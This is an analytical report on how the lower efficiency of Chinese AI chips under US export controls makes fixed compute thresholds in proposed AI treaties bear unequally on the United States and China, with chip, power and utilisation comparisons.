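# Unequal chip efficiency in the United States and China and the fairness of fixed compute thresholds

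## Compute thresholds and the export controls that divide the two countries' chips

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule on artificial intelligence (AI) takes effect. The rule may forbid a project, require a licence, or only require inspections. Computing power is an appealing measure because developers of the most capable AI systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge what an unfinished system will be able to do.

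A fixed compute threshold would matter most for the United States and China, where companies do most frontier AI work. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the chips that Chinese firms may buy, and Chinese developers have turned in part to domestic processors that do less computation per chip and per watt. A limit of 100,000 chips or 100 megawatts therefore caps the two countries at different levels of capability.

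### Units of computing power

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 950, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster, which can train one model as a single machine. Training sets the model's internal parameters, almost entirely by multiplying and adding numbers.

One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough, so a limit on total FLOP and a limit on speed restrict different projects.

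A chip's speed depends on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits represent each number. AI developers commonly use 16, 8 or 4 bits. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, explains that fewer bits allow more operations per second but typically cause more calculation errors. The speed on a chip's data sheet is a peak. A real training run reaches only a share of it, called the utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

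Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

US export rules use a measure that allows for the number format: total processing performance, or TPP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the formula as

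TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the TPP formula doubles MacTOPS. The count excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. For the H100 at 16 bits, 2 × MacTOPS is 989, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the chip performs about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is nearly the same.

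The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, adopted TPP in October 2023. Its 2022 rule had multiplied bits by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that neither the rule nor the industry defined an operation consistently. BIS (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it.

The H100 also serves as a unit for measuring the capacity of other chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or a TPP of 15,824, so dividing a cluster's total TPP by 15,824 gives its size in H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of accelerator shipments, compares peak 8-bit performance instead. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so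 a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

The two methods mostly give the same result, since peak speed usually doubles when the bit length halves. Nvidia's B300 is an exception because, according to IFP, it performs three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, which makes its TPP 50 per cent higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI warns that H100e is an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, which can differ from real performance.

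### Ceilings, triggers and the numbers proposed

A ceiling is a threshold that the parties agree not to cross. A trigger is a threshold that one state can declare alone, and it is meant to prompt a response when a rival crosses it.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that anyone can yet build superintelligence safely, and they have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) to be housed in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the founding members of the governing council, which would act by consensus, so either could veto a lasting change to these limits. Both countries would have to find the limits acceptable when they sign and as their hardware changes.

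States can deter one another without signing a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals whether it fails or succeeds. If it loses control of the system, every state is at risk. If it keeps control, it may gain a monopoly on power. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project first, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres, and the expectation that they will do so should discourage the attempt. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already exists among the AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends clearly communicated escalation ladders, data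 centres far from population centres, and more transparency about what those data centres do. It classes defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no purely technical fix. A state could define such a threshold as a number of chips or FLOP, and if it chose the number alone, it would not need to consider whether the limit was equally restrictive for both sides.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set compute thresholds, while the other four focus on verification and don't specify a number. The four that set thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

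| Proposal | Training total: prohibited above | Training total: licensed or monitored above | Speed: prohibited above | Speed or cluster size: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100e |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
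| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs at a thousandth of the compute at which Aguirre's does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would be illegal under their draft but would not even need a licence under Aguirre's. The Scher draft also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

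A limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 100 H100s, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals that of about 100,000. At 8 bits, half as many chips reach the same speed, so a limit in FLOP/s is incomplete without a number format.

Koopmanschap and Barten include electricity in their comparison as a way to find hidden sites, but they list no limit in megawatts. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s.

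### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

American export rules are one-sided compute thresholds, because Washington sets them and they limit what other countries' firms may obtain. The current controls began in October 2022 and have expanded since, "albeit in fits and starts", as the law firm Morrison Foerster put it in its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They cover finished chips and the means of making them. BIS justified the first controls by citing China's use of advanced computers for military planning, signals intelligence and the design of weapons, including nuclear ones.

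Nvidia responded to the limits on finished chips by making weaker products for the Chinese market. One of these, the H20, is a cut-down version of the H100 designed to fit under the thresholds. The H100 exceeds those thresholds almost tenfold, as does its successor, the H200, which has the same processor but more and faster memory. IFP rates the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20.

The controls on manufacturing apply further up the supply chain. BIS described their targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and that China does not make. The clearest example is lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced processes depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, all of which are built by one Dutch company, ASML. Without them, the Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's processors on older equipment, which is one reason the processors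 perform less computation per watt.

Memory is a second bottleneck. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it from idling. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to certain types of HBM. A year later IFP, which warned against selling better American chips to China, estimated that shortages of processors and HBM would limit China's 2026 output of AI chips to 1 to 2 per cent of US production.

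Some of this was foreseeable from the public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter wrote that China could probably develop its own advanced chips if it needed them, though slowly and at significant cost. Another reported that the controls had already boosted Chinese materials suppliers. BIS replied that it knew Chinese firms might try to fill the gap.

The United States partly reopened the market for finished chips in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of the product to China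 and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China after the US approved their export. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their US licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs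 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By November, the obstacle was the Chinese government, which had not approved large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong as a result, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). If Kessler's account in July was right, nearly all of them had arrived since then. Chinese regulators had earlier banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Mainland demand was still strong. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a late-October quote for an eight-chip server at roughly three times the price a year earlier, though the quote doesn't show that any servers sold at that price. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so admitting the Hong Kong stock would add about 600,000 H100e to the mainland's capacity.

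Chinese companies could also use chips that never entered China. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is. It restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how a Chinese firm that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one that someone else owned abroad.

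On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule that addresses that gap. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

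"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, the capacity of about 760 H100s and a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

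### The mixed Chinese fleet

Because of these controls, Chinese developers use several kinds of hardware. They buy accelerators from Huawei and other domestic makers. James judges that these makers had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. Chinese developers also still hold Nvidia chips that they bought legally, including H20s and now a small number of H200s. They also use smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad.

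Sales figures are a poor guide to which chips Chinese developers use for training. In December 2025 IFP found that they trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, because Huawei's software was prone to faults that were hard to fix, especially in large clusters. That finding is a year old, and the domestic share of training has probably grown with the supply of domestic chips, but it is still a reason not to assume that every Chinese cluster uses Huawei chips.

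Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Its authors write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. The firm's analysts have long seen more accelerators leave the factories than they can find in reported data centres outside China.

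The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships goods, while China records the country where they were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues concede that such mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. They infer from the price that many of the machines contain AI chips. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026.

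Prices are persuasive evidence that restricted chips are reaching China in quantity, but they support a figure much lower than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues value the trade visible in the 2026 statistics at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $11 billion buys about 220,000 accelerators, which would draw between 0.2 and 0.45 gigawatts at one to two kilowatts each. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts has to come from earlier years, from private sources that outsiders cannot check, and from chips re-exported from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source.

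At one to two kilowatts each, the 1.5 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's estimate is between 750,000 and 1.5 million accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI ownership data in which China owns 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If SemiAnalysis is right, the smuggled chips alone are comparable in number to all the chips attributed to China in the public data.

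The November rule has already disrupted these channels. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centre operators there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If the foreign supply does shrink, Chinese developers will depend more on domestic accelerators, and the difference in chip efficiency will matter more for any threshold. Large imports from the Hong Kong stock would have the opposite effect.

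## How much less a Chinese chip and a Chinese megawatt deliver

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the Chinese chip best suited to training, has between a quarter and a ninth of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, depending on the number format and the version of the Huawei chip. Eight-chip servers from the two companies have similar power ratings, so the gap in peak speed per megawatt is similar. The gap in real training runs is less certain because few developers publish their utilisation.

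### Peak speed per chip

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for reading the user's prompt, the first stage of answering a request. The 950DT has faster memory, and Huawei designed it for training and for generating the answer. In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI puts the B300's peak in 4-bit format at 13.5 petaFLOP/s (13.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 petaFLOP/s.

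The gap is widest at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' specifications page, *NVIDIA B300*, lists 4.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2.25 at 16. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, because Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed of the earlier B200 by half and did not change the other formats. The Ascend 950 is only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Nvidia promotes its 4-bit format for inference, which means running a finished model. For a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits, the B300 is four or five times as fast as the Ascend 950, rather than nearly seven times.

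| Peak speed in petaFLOP/s | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Ascend 950DT, fastest version | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.01 |
| Ascend 950DT in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| Ascend 950DT in Huawei's eight-chip server | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| B300's advantage | 4.1 to 5.3 times | 4.4 to 5.6 times | 6.7 to 8.7 times |

The 950DT has three rows because chipmakers commonly switch off the faulty cores on an imperfect chip and sell it as a slower version. In *ascend 910*, a set of notes on Huawei's accelerators, Lockwood reports from the company's white paper that the 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. The fastest version has the speeds in the second row. Huawei publishes only totals for its Atlas 950 cabinet, but dividing them by the cabinet's 64 chips gives the speeds that the white paper lists for 32 cores. Dividing the eight-chip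 server's totals by eight gives the 28-core speeds. Both products therefore appear to use slower versions than the one in most published comparisons.

At full specification, the B300's processor reaches 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits and draws up to 1,400 watts, compared with 13.5 petaFLOP/s and 1,200 watts for the version in the table.

The 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, slightly more than an H100's and half a B300's. Bandwidth helps most when a model generates text, because the chip then has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. The 950DT's lower price also narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, so per dollar the B300 provides 3.4 times the 4-bit speed and the same memory bandwidth. These per-dollar figures are rough because Huawei has published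 no authoritative price.

### Die size, density, packaging and memory

Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much silicon area for arithmetic as the Ascend 950, which accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold difference at 16 bits. The B300 joins two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 850 square millimetres each, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. The Ascend 950 joins two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI attributes the remaining factor of two to transistor density, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units.

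Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which are larger than the 950's. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly produced many of them. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Defects occur at a roughly constant density across a wafer, so the share of working dies falls exponentially as the dies get larger. In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70 per cent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies from the same process will. On the same assumption, 35 per cent of dies the size of the 950's would work, and 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's.

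The smaller dies made the 950 slower than the 910C at 16 bits, at 0.55 petaFLOP/s against about 0.78. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted the same decline in TPP and took it as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. The comparison slightly understates the 950's capability, because the 950 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C doesn't, so a developer who trains at 8 bits gets more from the newer chip.

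SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects that twofold advantage to last until at least 2030, because SMIC can't buy the machines it needs to catch up. TSMC makes the B300, a Blackwell chip, on an older process, so density explains less of the gap in 2026 than it will once Rubin is common.

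Huawei nonetheless plans to quadruple peak speed between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process is likely to raise density by only 20 per cent, so nearly all of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both are risky, because a single bad component can ruin a package of good ones. TSMC is also enlarging Nvidia's packages, from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

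Shortages of high-bandwidth memory limit how many fast chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, of which about 320,000 are 950DTs. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, built largely with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, whose substitute memory has a fifth of the B300's bandwidth. Together they amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

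### Performance per watt

The best-known comparison of power efficiency is between Huawei's and Nvidia's previous-generation systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the Huawei system delivers 300 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit format, almost double the Nvidia system's speed, but uses 4.1 times as much power.

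With 180 petaFLOP/s for the NVL72, the efficiency gap follows from two divisions:

300 / 180 = 1.67 times the speed

4.1 / 1.67 = 2.5 times the power per operation

The subtitle of the same article gives 2.6 times, and a figure of 2.3 also circulates. If both figures are based on the same speeds, they differ only in the power they imply. A ratio of 2.3 implies that CloudMatrix draws 3.8 times as much power as the NVL72, and 2.6 implies 4.3 times. This difference is small relative to the other uncertainties in the comparison.

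CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips as the NVL72, so each 910C, with its share of the network, draws about 77 per cent as much power as an Nvidia chip and does 31 per cent as much computing. Some of CloudMatrix's power goes to 6,912 optical transceivers, which Huawei needs because copper cables cannot carry fast signals across so many racks. Patel and colleagues considered the inefficiency tolerable for China, which has plenty of electricity and too few chips.

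The newer chips are simplest to compare in servers with eight accelerators. Huawei lists a maximum input power of 14.5 kilowatts for its eight-chip 950DT server, and Nvidia lists about 14 kilowatts for its DGX B300, which has eight B300s. Huawei's 64-chip cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts.

| Peak petaFLOP/s per kilowatt | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX B300 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 7.71 |
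| Huawei eight-chip server | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Huawei 64-chip cabinet | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Nvidia's advantage | 4.1 to 5.5 times | 4.4 to 5.8 times | 6.8 to 9.0 times |

The table uses 36 petaFLOP/s for the DGX B300 at 8 bits, which is eight times the speed of one chip. Nvidia's page lists 72, apparently because it counts the extra speed from skipping zeros. Using that figure would double the gap.

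At 16 bits, the efficiency gap has widened from about 2.5 times in the CloudMatrix comparison to at least four times. But these are power ratings, and a server may use much less in normal operation. Lockwood lists a card with the slowest 950PR at under 600 watts, half the rating of a B300. If the 950DT draws little more than that, Huawei's server would rarely approach 14.5 kilowatts, and the true gap would be smaller than the one in the table. Huawei's *Computing Power Test*, a manual for its diagnostic tool, shows a sample reading of 378 watts at full load, but it also tells users to disregard power readings from that test because the tool samples them too seldom. The cabinet figure, on the other hand, understates Huawei's power use because it leaves out the separate communications cabinets. The largest planned Atlas 950 system has one of these for every four compute cabinets.

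Nvidia says that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. This more likely refers to output on a particular workload than to peak speed. Epoch AI puts Rubin's peak speed at 35 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, which is 2.6 times that of the B300 and 3.5 times that of the first Blackwell chips. For peak speed per megawatt to rise 5.4-fold, Rubin would have to draw only about half the power of a B300, or two-thirds that of the first Blackwell chips. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply Nvidia's figure by the ratios in the table.

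### Utilisation in real training

Developers calculate utilisation differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, because it was only about 2 per cent of the total. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which tests training software on both Ascend and Nvidia chips, includes attention, which made up 26.5 per cent of the total for a very small model on Ascend.

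Developers also use different peak speeds to calculate utilisation. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which reports on training with 910C systems, uses about 0.353 petaFLOP/s per chip. Huawei's total for CloudMatrix works out at 0.78 petaFLOP/s per package, or 0.39 for each of the two dies. If the 0.353 figure also refers to one die, a run reported at 40 per cent utilisation would reach only 36 per cent of Huawei's headline speed.

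The strongest published results for Ascend come from Huawei's own researchers. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports utilisation above 50 per cent when training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 per cent for a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 chips. The second model is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised parts. This reduces arithmetic but requires the chips to exchange more data. Both runs predate the Ascend 950.

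Nvidia hardware doesn't guarantee higher utilisation. Beam, which also activates only some of its parameters at a time, reached 21 per cent on B300s in steady pre-training, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. At 21 per cent, a B300 delivers 0.47 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. If a 950DT matched the 30 per cent of *Pangu Ultra MoE*, it would deliver 0.16 petaFLOP/s, and the B300 would deliver 2.9 times as much instead of 4.1. Utilisation can therefore change the ratio by as much as the choice between two versions of the chip. This comparison doesn't show that high utilisation is easier to reach on Ascend chips, because the models, cluster sizes and engineering effort were all different.

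McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, although it has about 80 per cent of the H100's speed on paper. Lockwood's notes indicate that the finding concerned inference, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

Published utilisation figures also come from runs that worked, and a cluster may reach respectable utilisation yet fail too often to finish training a model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

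DeepSeek's V4 model was running on Huawei's Ascend 950 by June 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). In November, DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* carried a report that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for V5 in 2027. A successful training run would be stronger evidence than the Pangu reports, because DeepSeek is an outside customer that has already given up on Huawei's hardware once.

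### Larger systems and better software

Huawei argues that comparing single chips misses its main strength, which is connecting very large numbers of them. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's chairmen, promised an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs working as a single computer, and said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, a rack of Rubin chips due in 2026.

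Xu's comparison also implies a large gap per chip. The "144" in the Nvidia rack's name counts dies, but the rack holds 72 packages, so Nvidia has since renamed it NVL72. Huawei would be using 114 times as many packages to get 6.7 times the computing power, so each Rubin package would deliver about as much as 17 Ascend 950DTs. In the same speech, Xu predicted that the new SuperPoD would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system before it. It would have 21 times as many chips, so Huawei expected about 20 per cent less training performance per chip than in the older system.

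Under a threshold that counts chips or megawatts, better connections between chips can help a developer only by raising utilisation, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a B300 cluster runs at 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with the same number of 950DTs would need 174 per cent to match it at 8 bits. Even if the B300 cluster ran at Beam's 21 per cent, the 950DT cluster would need 86 per cent at 16 bits, far above anything in the Pangu reports. Good engineering at Huawei could narrow the gap considerably, but could close it only if Nvidia's customers ran their chips at very low utilisation.

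It is still unclear how far the large systems will raise utilisation. In Nvidia's current Blackwell racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all are sending at once. Between racks, the rate drops to about 100 gigabytes per second. Huawei's 384-chip system offers 400 gigabytes per second per chip across all 16 racks, which is useful for models too large for a single Nvidia rack. At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer guarantee every pair a path free of congestion, because it groups the chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips passes through shared links. The advertised rate is how fast each chip can send data into the network, and another chip may not receive data that fast.

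Mixture-of-experts models may suit this design. A developer can spread the experts over many chips, and the messages between them are small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in systems, but finds too little evidence from production use to assume that these systems make up for the weaker chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would settle this. Its current specifications for the Atlas 950 also only go up to 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number Xu announced.

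Software offers more room for improvement. On the same Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another, a difference of almost five times. Epoch AI rates Huawei's software platform, CANN, as years behind Nvidia's CUDA, but thinks it could improve quickly because Chinese developers are short of computing power and so have a strong reason to find and fix its faults. They also have more machines to work with. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

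### The forecast for 2027

Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits to the Ascend 950's 2 petaFLOP/s. McGuire, who opposes selling better American chips to China, had projected a gap of 17 times by the second half of 2027, using total processing performance (TPP) and the roadmaps that both companies published in 2025.

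The ratio of 17.5 compares peak speeds and assumes that the Ascend 950 will still be Huawei's best chip when Rubin is in wide use. That matched Huawei's original roadmap, which scheduled the next chip, the Ascend 960, for the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, according to Lockwood, Huawei moved the training version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei has said that the 960 will double the 950's speed, to 4 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. If it arrives on time, Rubin's peak speed will be about 8.75 times that of Huawei's newest chip. A Chinese cluster built in 2027 could still consist mostly of 950DTs, because a new chip takes months to reach customers in quantity and the 960DT needs the same scarce memory, and 17.5 would remain the right ratio for comparing that cluster's chips with Rubin.

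Beyond 2027, the estimates depend on products whose designs aren't final. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which has reportedly slipped to 2028, to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960. In late 2028, the Ascend 970 should come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, which appeared four years earlier. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking layers of logic, so that an older process can fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic on a far denser process.

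The gap in total production is likely to stay much larger than the gap per chip. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as the domestic supply would raise the 2028 share to only 11 per cent. Huawei would therefore struggle to produce enough chips to make up for their weakness across the whole country, although it could supply a few very large clusters.

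### Two reference clusters

Different kinds of threshold can be compared on the same two hypothetical clusters. One has 100,000 Nvidia B300s and the other has 100,000 of the fastest version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The Huawei cluster would use almost a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, which is a lot for one project but not impossible.

| | 100,000 B300s | 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | Ratio |
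|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.55 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits (FLOP/s) | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.03 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 |
| Peak speed at 4 bits (FLOP/s) | 13.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.01 × 10²⁰ | 6.7 |
| H100e, from TPP at 4 bits | about 340,000 | about 50,000 | 6.7 |
| H100e, from 8-bit speed | about 227,000 | about 52,000 | 4.4 |
| Power | about 190 megawatts | about 190 megawatts | 1 |
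| Assumed utilisation | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 1 |

The two H100e rows differ because of the B300's unusually high 4-bit speed. The power figure for the B300s comes from SemiAnalysis, which allows 1.9 kilowatts per chip for the accelerator, its host processor, networking and cooling. Huawei's ratings imply 1.6 to 1.8 kilowatts per Ascend chip before cooling and the communications cabinets. With a similar allowance for overheads, the Ascend cluster would need roughly 170 to 200 megawatts, so 190 megawatts is a reasonable value for both clusters.

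Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for both clusters is a simplification that isolates the difference in hardware. That figure is almost twice what Beam's developers achieved on B300s and lies between the two Pangu results. If the Ascend cluster ran at only 30 per cent while the B300s stayed at 40, the gap at 8 bits would grow from 4.4 to 5.8 times.

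## Limits on the number of chips and the conversion to a common unit

The simplest limit is on the number of chips. Inspectors can check it by counting, and nobody has to agree on how fast each chip is. But under a limit of 100,000 chips, the United States and China could each build its reference cluster, and the American cluster would have nearly seven times the peak speed of the Chinese one at 4 bits and 4.4 times at 8 bits.

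The usual remedy is to set the limit in a common unit such as the H100-equivalent (H100e), so that a weak chip uses up less of the allowance than a strong one. This removes most of the inequality in theory, but it leaves the conversion factors open to dispute, because different ways of comparing a B300 with an Ascend 950DT give ratios from 2 to 10.

### A bare count of chips

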